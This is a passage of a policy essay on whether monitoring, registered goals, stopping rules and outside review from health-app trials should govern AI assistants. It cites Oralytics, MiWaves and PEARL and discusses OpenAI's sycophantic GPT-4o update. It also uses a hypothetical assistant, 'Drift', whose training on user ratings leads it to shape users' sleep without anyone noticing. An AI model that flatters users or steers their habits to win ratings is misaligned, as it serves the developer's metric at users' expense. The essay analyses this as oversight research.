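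### What went wrong in Oralytics and MiWaves

The monitoring did catch plenty of other problems. The table shows the main ones.

| Fault | How it came to light | Who was affected | How fast the team fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oralytics: the algorithm's software crashed twice | Automatic alert | 23 people, then 24 | By the next day |
| Oralytics: lost connection to its database three times | Automatic alert | 1, 1 and 5 people | Restarted after each alert, cause still unknown |
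| Oralytics: too many requests for app data | Automatic alert | 1 person | After six days |
| Oralytics: blank prompt schedules | Staff saw it on a dashboard | Some participants | Next business day |
| MiWaves: actions meant for other people | Monitoring on the first day | Some participants | Within one day |
| MiWaves: server ran out of memory twice | The system crashed | Not reported | More memory and a new alert |

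The crashes did little damage because each phone already held a schedule. The blank schedules are more worrying. The algorithm was working properly, but the program that passed its decisions to the phones didn't wait long enough to collect everyone's schedule, so it sent some participants blank ones. No automatic alert caught this. Clinic staff checked the dashboard every day and noticed that very few people had any prompts scheduled.

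The MiWaves fault began when the team, which had recruited through social media, removed several people on the first day after finding that they were fraudulent. The removals were sensible, but nobody had arranged for the algorithm to receive this information. Its list of participants no longer matched the real one, so some people got the action it had chosen for someone else. The mix-up was minor because the only possible actions were sending a prompt or sending nothing, but an assistant that confused two users could send one person's drinking goal to another.

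The Oralytics team recorded no red faults, but two problems fit its own definition of red. The blank schedules left people without prompts, yet the team classed them as green. An error in saving data spoiled the records of seven participants, or 9% of the trial. This may be because the team's definition of fidelity covers only faults that the algorithm causes or controls. That distinction helps engineers decide who should fix a problem, but participants don't care whose software failed, so the severity rating should depend on what happened to them.

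The scheme also checks only for technical failures. Trella and colleagues exclude poor starting assumptions and changes in people's behavior from their definition of compromised learning. If the algorithm had received all its data correctly but learned to prompt people at moments that made them miserable, only the alert for too many prompts could have caught the problem. Trella and colleagues say that language models will need new kinds of monitoring because their output is less predictable.

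Even so, this kind of oversight takes little work to set up. For Oralytics, one experienced developer and one junior engineer built the monitoring in under two months. For MiWaves, one researcher spent three weeks planning the software and three months building it. Its checks were more specific, which made faults quicker to diagnose. A company that serves millions of people has the resources to do at least as much.

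### Records that let others check

For each decision, Oralytics recorded the participant's state, the probability of a prompt, the action, the reward, the version of the learned weights and the seed, a number that fixes the outcome of a random draw. The team also logged changes to the code. To check a decision, a researcher can recalculate the probability from the stored state and weights, then repeat the draw with the same seed. If the result doesn't match the recorded action, something went wrong.

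Analysts also need the probabilities to correct for the algorithm's habit of prompting more often in some states than in others. A simple correction weights each outcome by how unlikely its action was:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(\frac{A_k Y_k}{\pi_k} - \frac{(1-A_k)Y_k}{1-\pi_k}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of decision points, $Y_k$ is the brushing after decision point $k$, $A_k$ is 1 if the person got a prompt and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_k$ is the probability of a prompt. If that probability was 80%, an evening with a prompt counts 1.25 times, and an evening without one, being rarer, counts five times. Later researchers might not have been able to work out $\pi_k$ if the team hadn't saved it.

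The PEARL paper, for example, leaves unclear how often the software followed the algorithm's recommendations. Outsiders could settle this if Google published its records of the probabilities of past nudges, which it must have had because it used them to train the algorithm.

The Oralytics team promised to share its data, with names removed, with researchers who show that an ethics board has reviewed their plans. The data will be available 12 months after the team publishes its main analysis, which it doesn't appear to have done yet.

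### When the research rules apply

The Common Rule is the main US regulation on research with people. It defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", and it covers studies that federal agencies conduct or fund. Separate but similar rules cover studies of drugs and medical devices, whoever funds them.

The Common Rule usually doesn't cover product tuning, because the company pays for it and aims to improve that product rather than learn something that applies elsewhere. An A/B test that gives 100,000 people a more persuasive assistant can be as systematic as any trial and still fall outside the rule. PEARL was also privately sponsored, but Google still sought an IRB's approval, perhaps partly because it wanted to publish the results and medical journals generally require ethics review. This creates an awkward incentive for companies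 to keep what they learn about influencing people to themselves, since publishing it brings more scrutiny.

### Wellness products and medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which products to regulate as medical devices mainly by what their makers say they are for. Under US law, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle is not a medical device if it is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease. The agency's guidance *General Wellness: Policy for Low Risk Devices*, revised in January 2026, also allows low-risk products to mention disease in limited ways, such as by saying that exercise may help reduce the risk of heart disease. The revision loosened the policy for wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure for wellness purposes.

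PEARL's walking nudges clearly count as wellness. The Oralytics entry also lists the trial as not studying an FDA-regulated device, although it ultimately aims to reduce dental disease. The agency has said that it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against apps that just send motivational messages to people who are quitting smoking or recovering from addiction, so it probably wouldn't enforce them against an app like MARS either. But in 2017 the FDA authorized reSET, a prescription app that delivers therapy for substance use disorder, as a medical device. An app like MiWaves could count as a wellness product or a medical device, depending on whether its maker offered it as help with cutting down or as treatment for a disorder.

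The makers of general assistants can usually avoid device rules by not claiming to treat anything, even if many users discuss their depression with the product every night. A company that declared a health goal would come closer to regulation. It could promise to help people go to bed earlier with little risk of regulation, but a promise to treat insomnia would probably make that feature a device. The law therefore gives companies a reason to be vague about which behavior they want to change, while the health trials require that behavior to be stated clearly.

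### Can a board review a system that keeps learning?

An institutional review board reads a protocol before the study starts, but a learning algorithm's decisions depend on data that don't exist yet. Since 2019, the revised Common Rule has not required annual review of most minimal-risk studies. Under the rule, boards are also not supposed to weigh the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A board could therefore approve a harmless trial of persuasive messages without considering how a company might later use the most persuasive ones.

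One reply is that a board can review the limits on learning without knowing what the algorithm will learn. A board that found the highest possible dose of Oralytics prompts acceptable didn't need to predict how the algorithm would behave. This is a good answer for trials where the algorithm chooses among a few actions, but not for an assistant that can write almost anything.

Makers of AI medical devices can ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes they expect to make, how they will test each one, and what could go wrong. They can then update the device within the plan without applying again. An IRB could do the same for a learning system by approving the tests that every new version must pass. This only works if the tests measure the right thing. Google's weekly check on held-out data, for instance, could show whether a new model predicted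 step counts well, but not whether people had started to resent the nudges.

A monitoring committee would address a different problem, because it sees what happens after approval. But it relies on the outcome data that someone has chosen to collect, so it would have known no more than anyone else about how participants felt if nobody had asked them.

### What release testing already covers

AI companies already have equivalents of several of these stages. Automated tests before release resemble the simulations, and trials with staff or a small share of users resemble the pilots. Returning to an earlier model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025, is a fallback method. It can't undo what users did on the faulty model's advice, but a health app's fallback has the same limit.

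These tests are less independent than the review of a trial. Google could not approve its own trial, but a company testing its own model usually writes the standards, runs the tests and decides whether to release the model.

Testing before release also misses some kinds of harm. A model that was honest and followed instructions but gradually got people to sleep less might pass every test, because the harm would appear only in users' lives.

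A staged rollout can catch some of that harm. The company gives the new model to a few users first, watches what happens to them, and widens access only as evidence builds up.

The size of each stage limits what it can show. If none of $n$ users has a serious problem, the true rate could still be as high as about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

with 95% confidence. After 100 users that is 3%, and after 500 it is 0.6%. Among a million users, a rate of 0.6% would mean 6,000 people with a serious problem. An assistant would therefore need much larger stages, and the company would have to start counting again whenever it replaced the model.

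### A registered objective for an assistant

Suppose a company wants its assistant to help people go to bed earlier, and it changes the underlying model every few weeks. It could register the goal publicly before launch, much as the Oralytics team did. The entry would specify the behavior (bedtime), the users (adults who have asked for this help) and the measure (a wearable's record, or a short weekly question for people without one). It would also state the most the assistant may do, such as sending one message each evening, and list every signal the company uses to train or choose models for this feature, so that anyone could see whether return visits were among them.

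The registry entry would stay the same when the company replaced its model, just as the Oralytics reward stayed the same while the weights changed. The company would have to show that each new model still helped people get to bed earlier. It could amend the entry, but the registry would keep the old version with its date. Most conversations have no behavioral goal, and for those the company could register the measures it uses to choose between models. Such an entry would be less informative, but it would reveal whether a company that promises not to optimize for time spent still uses that measure to choose which models to release.

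### A stopping rule

A stopping rule specifies in advance which result will halt the rollout. Suppose 5% of users say the assistant often keeps them up later than they want. The company gives the new model to 10,000 randomly chosen people, compares them with 10,000 who keep the old one, and commits to stopping if the share who say this is at least one percentage point higher in the new group. With groups this large, chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. If the new model really raised the share by 1.5 points, the company would stop the rollout about 94% of the time.

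The company would want to check more than once, but each extra check adds a chance of a false alarm. If it tested the accumulating data ten times at the common 5% significance threshold, it would find a "significant" difference about 19% of the time even if the models were equally good. Clinical trials deal with this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. The one-point rule is strict enough that ten checks would add few false alarms, and a false alarm would only delay an update.

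Frequent releases create a harder problem. If the company compares each model only with the one before it, small harms can build up without ever breaking the rule. Twelve monthly releases that each added 0.3 points would probably all pass, yet together they would raise the share from 5% to 8.6%. The company should therefore also compare each model with a fixed starting point, which would trigger the rule at around the fourth release. It could use the level it registered at launch, or keep a small group of willing users on an older model. The older model would give a cleaner comparison, because people's sleep may change for reasons unrelated to the assistant, but those users would miss improvements.

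An average can also hide severe harm to a few people. The rule would need a separate trigger for serious incidents, such as a credible report that the assistant encouraged someone to stop taking a necessary medicine. One such report wouldn't prove the model was at fault, but it should be enough to start a review without waiting for a statistical result.

### An outside reviewer

No outside board could examine a new model every few weeks as carefully as an IRB examines a protocol. Instead, a new model that stayed within the registered limits, such as one that sent the same single evening message, could be required only to pass the agreed tests, and the board would check the results afterward. The company would need advance approval to change the limits, for example by sending a second message, using a new kind of personal data or adding a new reward signal. Under this rule, OpenAI would have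 needed approval before training GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up ratings.

The reviewer would also need to see the raw results, because a company can choose which ones to put in a summary. For messages that the assistant sends unprompted, the company could store the text, the model version, the goal the message served and the probability of sending it, as Oralytics did. Full records of ordinary conversations would seriously threaten privacy, so the reviewer should see only a sample from users who have agreed to share theirs.

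The reviewer must be able to halt a rollout, and the company must not be able to dismiss a reviewer who does. Review boards such as Advarra earn fees from the companies whose studies they review, and a company that dislikes one board's decisions can take its next study to another. For AI assistants, an industry fund could pay the reviewers, and a regulator could assign them for fixed terms. The company would still know far more about its product than any reviewer, so reviewers would need to be able to read code and analyze data as well as judge ethics.

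## Do the reasons behind these norms apply to general AI assistants?

Registered goals, stopping rules and outside reviewers would cost an AI company time and money, and the company could reasonably ask why it should accept them. Publishers don't need an ethics board to sell a diet book. The argument for holding assistants to something like the norms of health trials has four premises:

1. Assistants change what their users do.
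2. Companies tune assistants on users' responses.
3. The health norms exist because researchers are unsure what their systems will do, know more about them than participants do, and have interests of their own. They don't exist because the subject is health.
4. Companies that build assistants are in the same position.

If all four are true, some version of the norms should apply to assistants.

Two hypothetical assistants, Aim and Drift, have ten million users each. Aim's company announces that it wants to help people go to bed earlier, and Aim sends its users one message each evening. Drift's company has never thought about sleep. It trains Drift on users' ratings, and because tired people give poor ratings, Drift has learned to end conversations after midnight. Both assistants get users to bed 20 minutes earlier on average. The health norms apply easily to Aim because its company chose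 the outcome and declared it. The argument is interesting mainly because it would also cover Drift.

### Influence and tuning

There is fairly good evidence that people act on an assistant's advice, but much weaker evidence for anything like Drift. Most participants in the UK trial said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, even though Luettgau and colleagues had told them to treat it with caution. The researchers also cite surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of users regularly ask for personal advice. But a diet book also changes behavior this way, with the reader's full cooperation. The evidence for unrequested influence comes mostly from companion apps and short experiments on values. For habits such as sleep, the first premise is plausible, but nobody has tested it well.

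Companies do tune assistants on users' responses, though ratings don't show what users did next. Drift can shape users' sleep even though it has no data on when they go to bed. An algorithm rewarded for brushing, such as Oralytics, is unlikely to learn to change anything else, whereas training on ratings can strengthen any habit that happens to go with a high rating. Drift's effect on sleep is good only by luck. If the next version's users enjoy long late-night conversations and rate them highly, the same training could move bedtimes 20 minutes later, and the company's data wouldn't show the problem.

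### What the health norms are for

A dentist can tell patients to brush longer without asking a review board, so the norms don't apply just because the subject is health. The Facebook and Zurich experiments had nothing to do with health, yet both drew criticism for ignoring consent. Both points support the third premise, since consent, declared outcomes and limits on prompts mostly guard against ignorance and self-interest, whatever the subject.

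A serious objection to this premise is that trial participants are owed special protection because they accept some risk or inconvenience so that other people can learn from it. Oralytics, for example, kept the chance of a prompt at 20% or more even for people whom prompts didn't help, because the researchers needed the comparison. Someone who asks an assistant for a recipe is a customer, and nobody is exposing them to risk for the sake of science.

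Personal trainers also try to change people's habits. They can't be sure what will work, they know more than their clients, and they earn more when clients keep coming back. All three reasons in the third premise therefore apply to them, but few people think trainers need a review board. The premise seems to leave out the main reason for the norms, which is that researchers use some people to gain knowledge for others.

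### The line between research and practice

In US research ethics, this distinction goes back to the Belmont Report (reproduced by the US Department of Health and Human Services as *Read the Belmont Report*), which a national commission published in 1979. It followed scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left poor Black men with syphilis untreated long after an effective treatment existed. The commission defined practice, for the most part, as interventions "designed solely to enhance the well-being of an individual patient or client", with a reasonable expectation of success. It defined research as activity that aims at generalizable knowledge, and said that any activity with an element of research needs review. It suggested that research volunteers may want to know more about the risks than patients do, because volunteers don't need the procedure for their own care.

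By this standard an ordinary conversation with an assistant isn't research, but it may still need oversight. *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics* (Beauchamp and Saghai, 2012) traces the distinction to Senate hearings in 1973. One witness, Jay Katz, warned that researchers were increasingly calling their studies therapy to avoid the rules. Members of the commission knew that much of ordinary medicine was untested, and some suspected that innovative treatments could be riskier than well-designed research. But their job was to protect research subjects, and one member, Robert Cooke, said that a bill covering medical practice would never have got out of committee. Largely for these reasons, they didn't extend oversight to medical practice, and they never concluded that it was safe.

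Medical practice also had its own protections, including licensing, malpractice suits and a doctor's duty to the patient. Assistants aren't licensed, and they don't fit the commission's definition of practice, since a company that wants good ratings isn't acting solely for its users' well-being. It would be strange if users had neither kind of protection because assistants are neither research nor practice. A footnote in the HHS text shows that the commission didn't mean to settle such cases, because it declined to make policy on "social experimentation" and left the subject to a successor.

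Some users are also closer to research subjects than the objection implies. OpenAI tested its sycophantic update on a small share of users to decide whether to release it to everyone. People whose ratings train the next version also produce knowledge that mostly benefits the company and later users. The company could argue that knowledge about one product isn't generalizable, but Beauchamp and Saghai point out that nobody has carefully analyzed what "generalizable" means here. A finding about ten million users is arguably more general than one about the 72 people in the Oralytics analysis.

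The trainer example is harder to answer. It helps that a client knows what the trainer is trying to do, and that the trainer can tell when the client gets hurt. Aim's users also know its goal, and its company at least has a reason to check their bedtimes. Drift's users don't know there is anything to object to, and its company isn't checking how it affects them.

Even so, the objection is partly right. Using a finished assistant doesn't expose anyone to risk for the sake of knowledge, so users aren't owed everything that research subjects are. Some reasons for the health norms are specific to research, and they apply to assistants only when a company runs tests on its users or trains on their data. Redefining research to get around this limit would be a mistake. Bioethics Today's *Rethinking the Belmont Report* warns that changing the definition could free some current research from its ethical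 standards. Separate rules for products would avoid that risk.

### Whether AI companies are in the same position

The fourth premise holds up well for the reasons that aren't specific to research.

| Reason for the norms | Oralytics | Aim | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain effects | Researchers didn't know when prompts would help | The company doesn't know whom an earlier bedtime will suit | The company doesn't know there is an effect |
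| Unequal knowledge | Researchers could compare all participants | The company can compare all users | The company could discover the effect, but a user probably couldn't |
| Conflict of interest | Researchers want complete data and publishable results | The company wants a feature that sells | The company wants high ratings |

The gap in knowledge can be much wider than in a trial. Suppose bedtimes differ between people with a standard deviation of 60 minutes, and a company wants an 80% chance of detecting a one-minute shift. The number of users it needs in each of two random groups is about

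$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2 \times 60^2}{1^2} \approx 56{,}000$$

where 2.8 is the standard multiplier for that chance of detection at the usual 5% significance threshold. A company with ten million users can easily find 112,000 for a test, but no individual would notice going to bed one minute later. The company can therefore learn to influence people in ways that they can't detect in their own lives.

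### A double standard about experiments

Suppose Drift's company has a new version and wonders how it will affect sleep. It could release the new version to everyone, or give it to a random half of users and compare the two groups. The test would expose fewer people to the new version and produce evidence about its effects. It would also look more like research and probably attract more criticism.

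Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, examined this reaction in 16 studies with 5,873 people. In the first, 413 people read about a hospital director who wants to prevent infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Each person rated one version of the director's decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). Printing the precautions on doctors' badges scored 3.93 and putting them on posters scored 4.35. Randomly assigning patients to one or the other, to find out which worked better, scored 2.74.

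The researchers found the same pattern in six of seven scenarios outside the hospital. In one about retirement plans, 19% of people objected to each policy on its own and 37% objected to comparing them. Healthcare workers reacted much as the public did. In four experiments where the team analyzed people's explanations, about 18% of those who read about a test complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy applied to everyone made the same complaint, although those descriptions didn't mention consent either.

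Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offer a simpler explanation. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, a dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each unacceptable to 30%, but an experiment that assigns them at random is unacceptable to 60%, even if none of these people dislike experiments. Dietvorst and colleagues reanalyzed seven of the scenarios by comparing the experiment with each person's less-preferred policy. They had to estimate that comparison because nobody had rated both policies. The experiment scored 3.48 and the less-preferred policy 3.44, so the aversion disappeared.

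Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the test comparing them. In four of five scenarios, the test scored lower than even the less-preferred policy. About 24% of people objected to the test but to neither policy. However, 37% ranked the test as the best of the three options.

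A third team, Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis, ran seven studies with different wording, more countries and more ways to respond. According to Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, they found the aversion only in the study that exactly repeated one of the originals. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the other six studies changed so many things at once that nobody can tell which change mattered, and that some of their measures did show aversion. Most likely, a minority of people hold this double standard, and the wording affects how many do.

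The moral point doesn't depend on the exact share. If two versions of Drift are equally acceptable, users have no more reason to object to a test comparing them than to the release of either one. Rules that applied only to tests would encourage companies to release untested changes to everyone. Meyer and colleagues describe how the education company Pearson drew criticism for testing encouraging messages in its software. Students who saw no encouragement attempted more problems, so without the test Pearson might well have given everyone the worse version.

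This is a good argument against regulating tests more strictly than releases, but not against regulating both. Meyer and colleagues accept that people can often reasonably demand to be asked for their consent before anyone imposes an untested policy on them. A company could owe its users the same protection whether it tests a change or releases it without testing.

The comparison also leaves out the cumulative effect of repeated tests. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* describes the risk of A/B tests on social media as usually minimal, though it recommends consent or a later explanation for sensitive or manipulative ones. That assessment is reasonable for a single test of two ways to say goodnight. But if a company runs hundreds of harmless tests and always keeps the version with longer conversations, it can end up with an assistant that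 is hard to leave, and reviewing each test separately could miss that.

### How assistants differ from health apps

General assistants don't target a single behavior, which weakens the case for applying these norms to them. Drift's company has no bedtime goal to declare. It could check for side effects on users' habits, but it couldn't check every habit, so any duty to check would have to be limited to a few important ones.

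It also matters that users start most conversations, because asking for advice is a way of consenting to it. That consent covers only what the person asked about, so a user who wants help with a spreadsheet hasn't agreed to let Drift try to change their bedtime.

The lack of an end date, however, strengthens the case for applying these norms to assistants. Oralytics stopped prompting each person after 70 days, while an assistant can influence someone for years. Twenty minutes a night adds up to about 122 hours over a year. A product also has no set date, as a trial does, when somebody has to analyze how it affected people.

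Rare harms matter more when there are very many users. Luettgau and colleagues estimate that without their filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. At that rate, if ten million people each had one such conversation, about 96,000 would see a potentially harmful reply. Newer models may do better than the 2024 version of GPT-4o used in that trial. A large user base makes prevention more valuable and spreads the cost of monitoring over more people. It doesn't increase the risk to any one person, so it doesn't by itself mean that each user is owed more.

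Frequent updates make the norms harder to apply but also more necessary, because any update could reverse Drift's effect on sleep. Evidence that last month's version was harmless only roughly indicates whether this month's version is harmless.

Commercial aims strengthen the case for applying these norms to general assistants, though perhaps less than critics of the industry would expect. PEARL was a company's trial and still had consent forms and an outside board, while university researchers ran the secret Reddit experiment. A company that sells subscriptions also has a reason not to exhaust its customers. But it needs them only to keep paying, and people who enjoy the product may do so even if they sleep badly because of it.

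### The cost of caution

Caution would have drawbacks for users as well as companies. If a review delayed Aim by six months, each user would lose about 60 hours of extra sleep, assuming they would have got up at their usual time. If developers feared every kind of influence, their assistant might never mention that it was late, or suggest seeing a doctor about a persistent cough. People often want this kind of influence, and some have nobody else to provide it.

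It is uncertain how much benefit they would lose, since the advice in the UK trial brought no lasting gain in well-being. Aim's company would at least know how much its product had changed bedtimes, because it had set out to measure them. For low-risk goals like this one, a short public description and a check of the results might be enough, and would cause little delay.

A badly designed rule could do more damage than the delay. If the norms applied only to companies that declare a behavioral goal, Aim's company would bear the whole burden of compliance and Drift's would bear none. Aim's company could escape that burden by withdrawing its announcement and training on ratings instead. The assistant would then influence users in ways that nobody had declared or measured. The duties should therefore depend on how much an assistant is likely to affect people and what could go wrong, whether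 or not anyone has announced a goal.

### Duties of loyalty, consumer protection and other models

Trella and colleagues expect many of their ideas for monitoring algorithms to work in online education, advertising and tests of user interfaces. They are probably right, since software fails in similar ways everywhere. But an advertiser could use the same alerts, backups and records to run a manipulative campaign more reliably. These methods help a system do what its designers intended, so another norm has to govern those intentions.

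One candidate is a duty of loyalty like a doctor's or a lawyer's, which requires them to put the client's interests ahead of their own and avoid or disclose conflicts. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed similar duties for online companies that hold people's data, calling them "information fiduciaries". Loyalty suits assistants in ways that trial norms don't, because it needs no single target or formal study and applies even to a one-off question about a tax form. Drift's company would clearly be disloyal if it learned that its assistant was keeping people up and left it alone because ratings were high.

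Lina Khan and David Pozen object that directors already owe duties to their company and its shareholders, which can conflict with loyalty to users. A lawyer who faces such a conflict may have to give up the client, but an AI company can't give up all its users. A loyal company can also be wrong about what helps its users. Doctors gave about 40,000 women with breast cancer high-dose chemotherapy and a bone marrow transplant, and many of these doctors sincerely believed that it would be wrong to withhold the treatment. Only about 1,000 women took part in the trial that eventually found no benefit over standard care. Drift's company could be sincerely mistaken about sleep in the same way.

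Consumer protection law requires less of companies and is easier to enforce. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against practices that cause substantial injury, if consumers can't reasonably avoid it and the benefits don't outweigh it. A small harm to many people can count as substantial. If an update to Drift made people go to bed 20 minutes later without their noticing, they could hardly have avoided it, so the law might apply. But someone would first have to discover the effect and show that it was harmful. The company has no general duty to look for such effects and may be safer if it doesn't.

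*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024), a report led by researchers at Google DeepMind, treats alignment as a relationship among the assistant, the user, the developer and society. It considers an assistant misaligned if it unduly favors one of them at another's expense. This definition covers problems that the trial norms barely address, such as an assistant that helps its user harm someone else. It also makes the direction of Drift's effect matter, because earlier bedtimes may suit both the user and the developer, while later bedtimes that earn higher ratings would favor the developer at the user's expense.

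Applying any of these models to Drift requires finding out what has happened to its users' sleep. The trial norms are worse than loyalty, consumer law and Gabriel and colleagues' account at explaining which kinds of influence are wrong, but better at making the people who run a system measure its influence. They would therefore work best alongside one of the other models.
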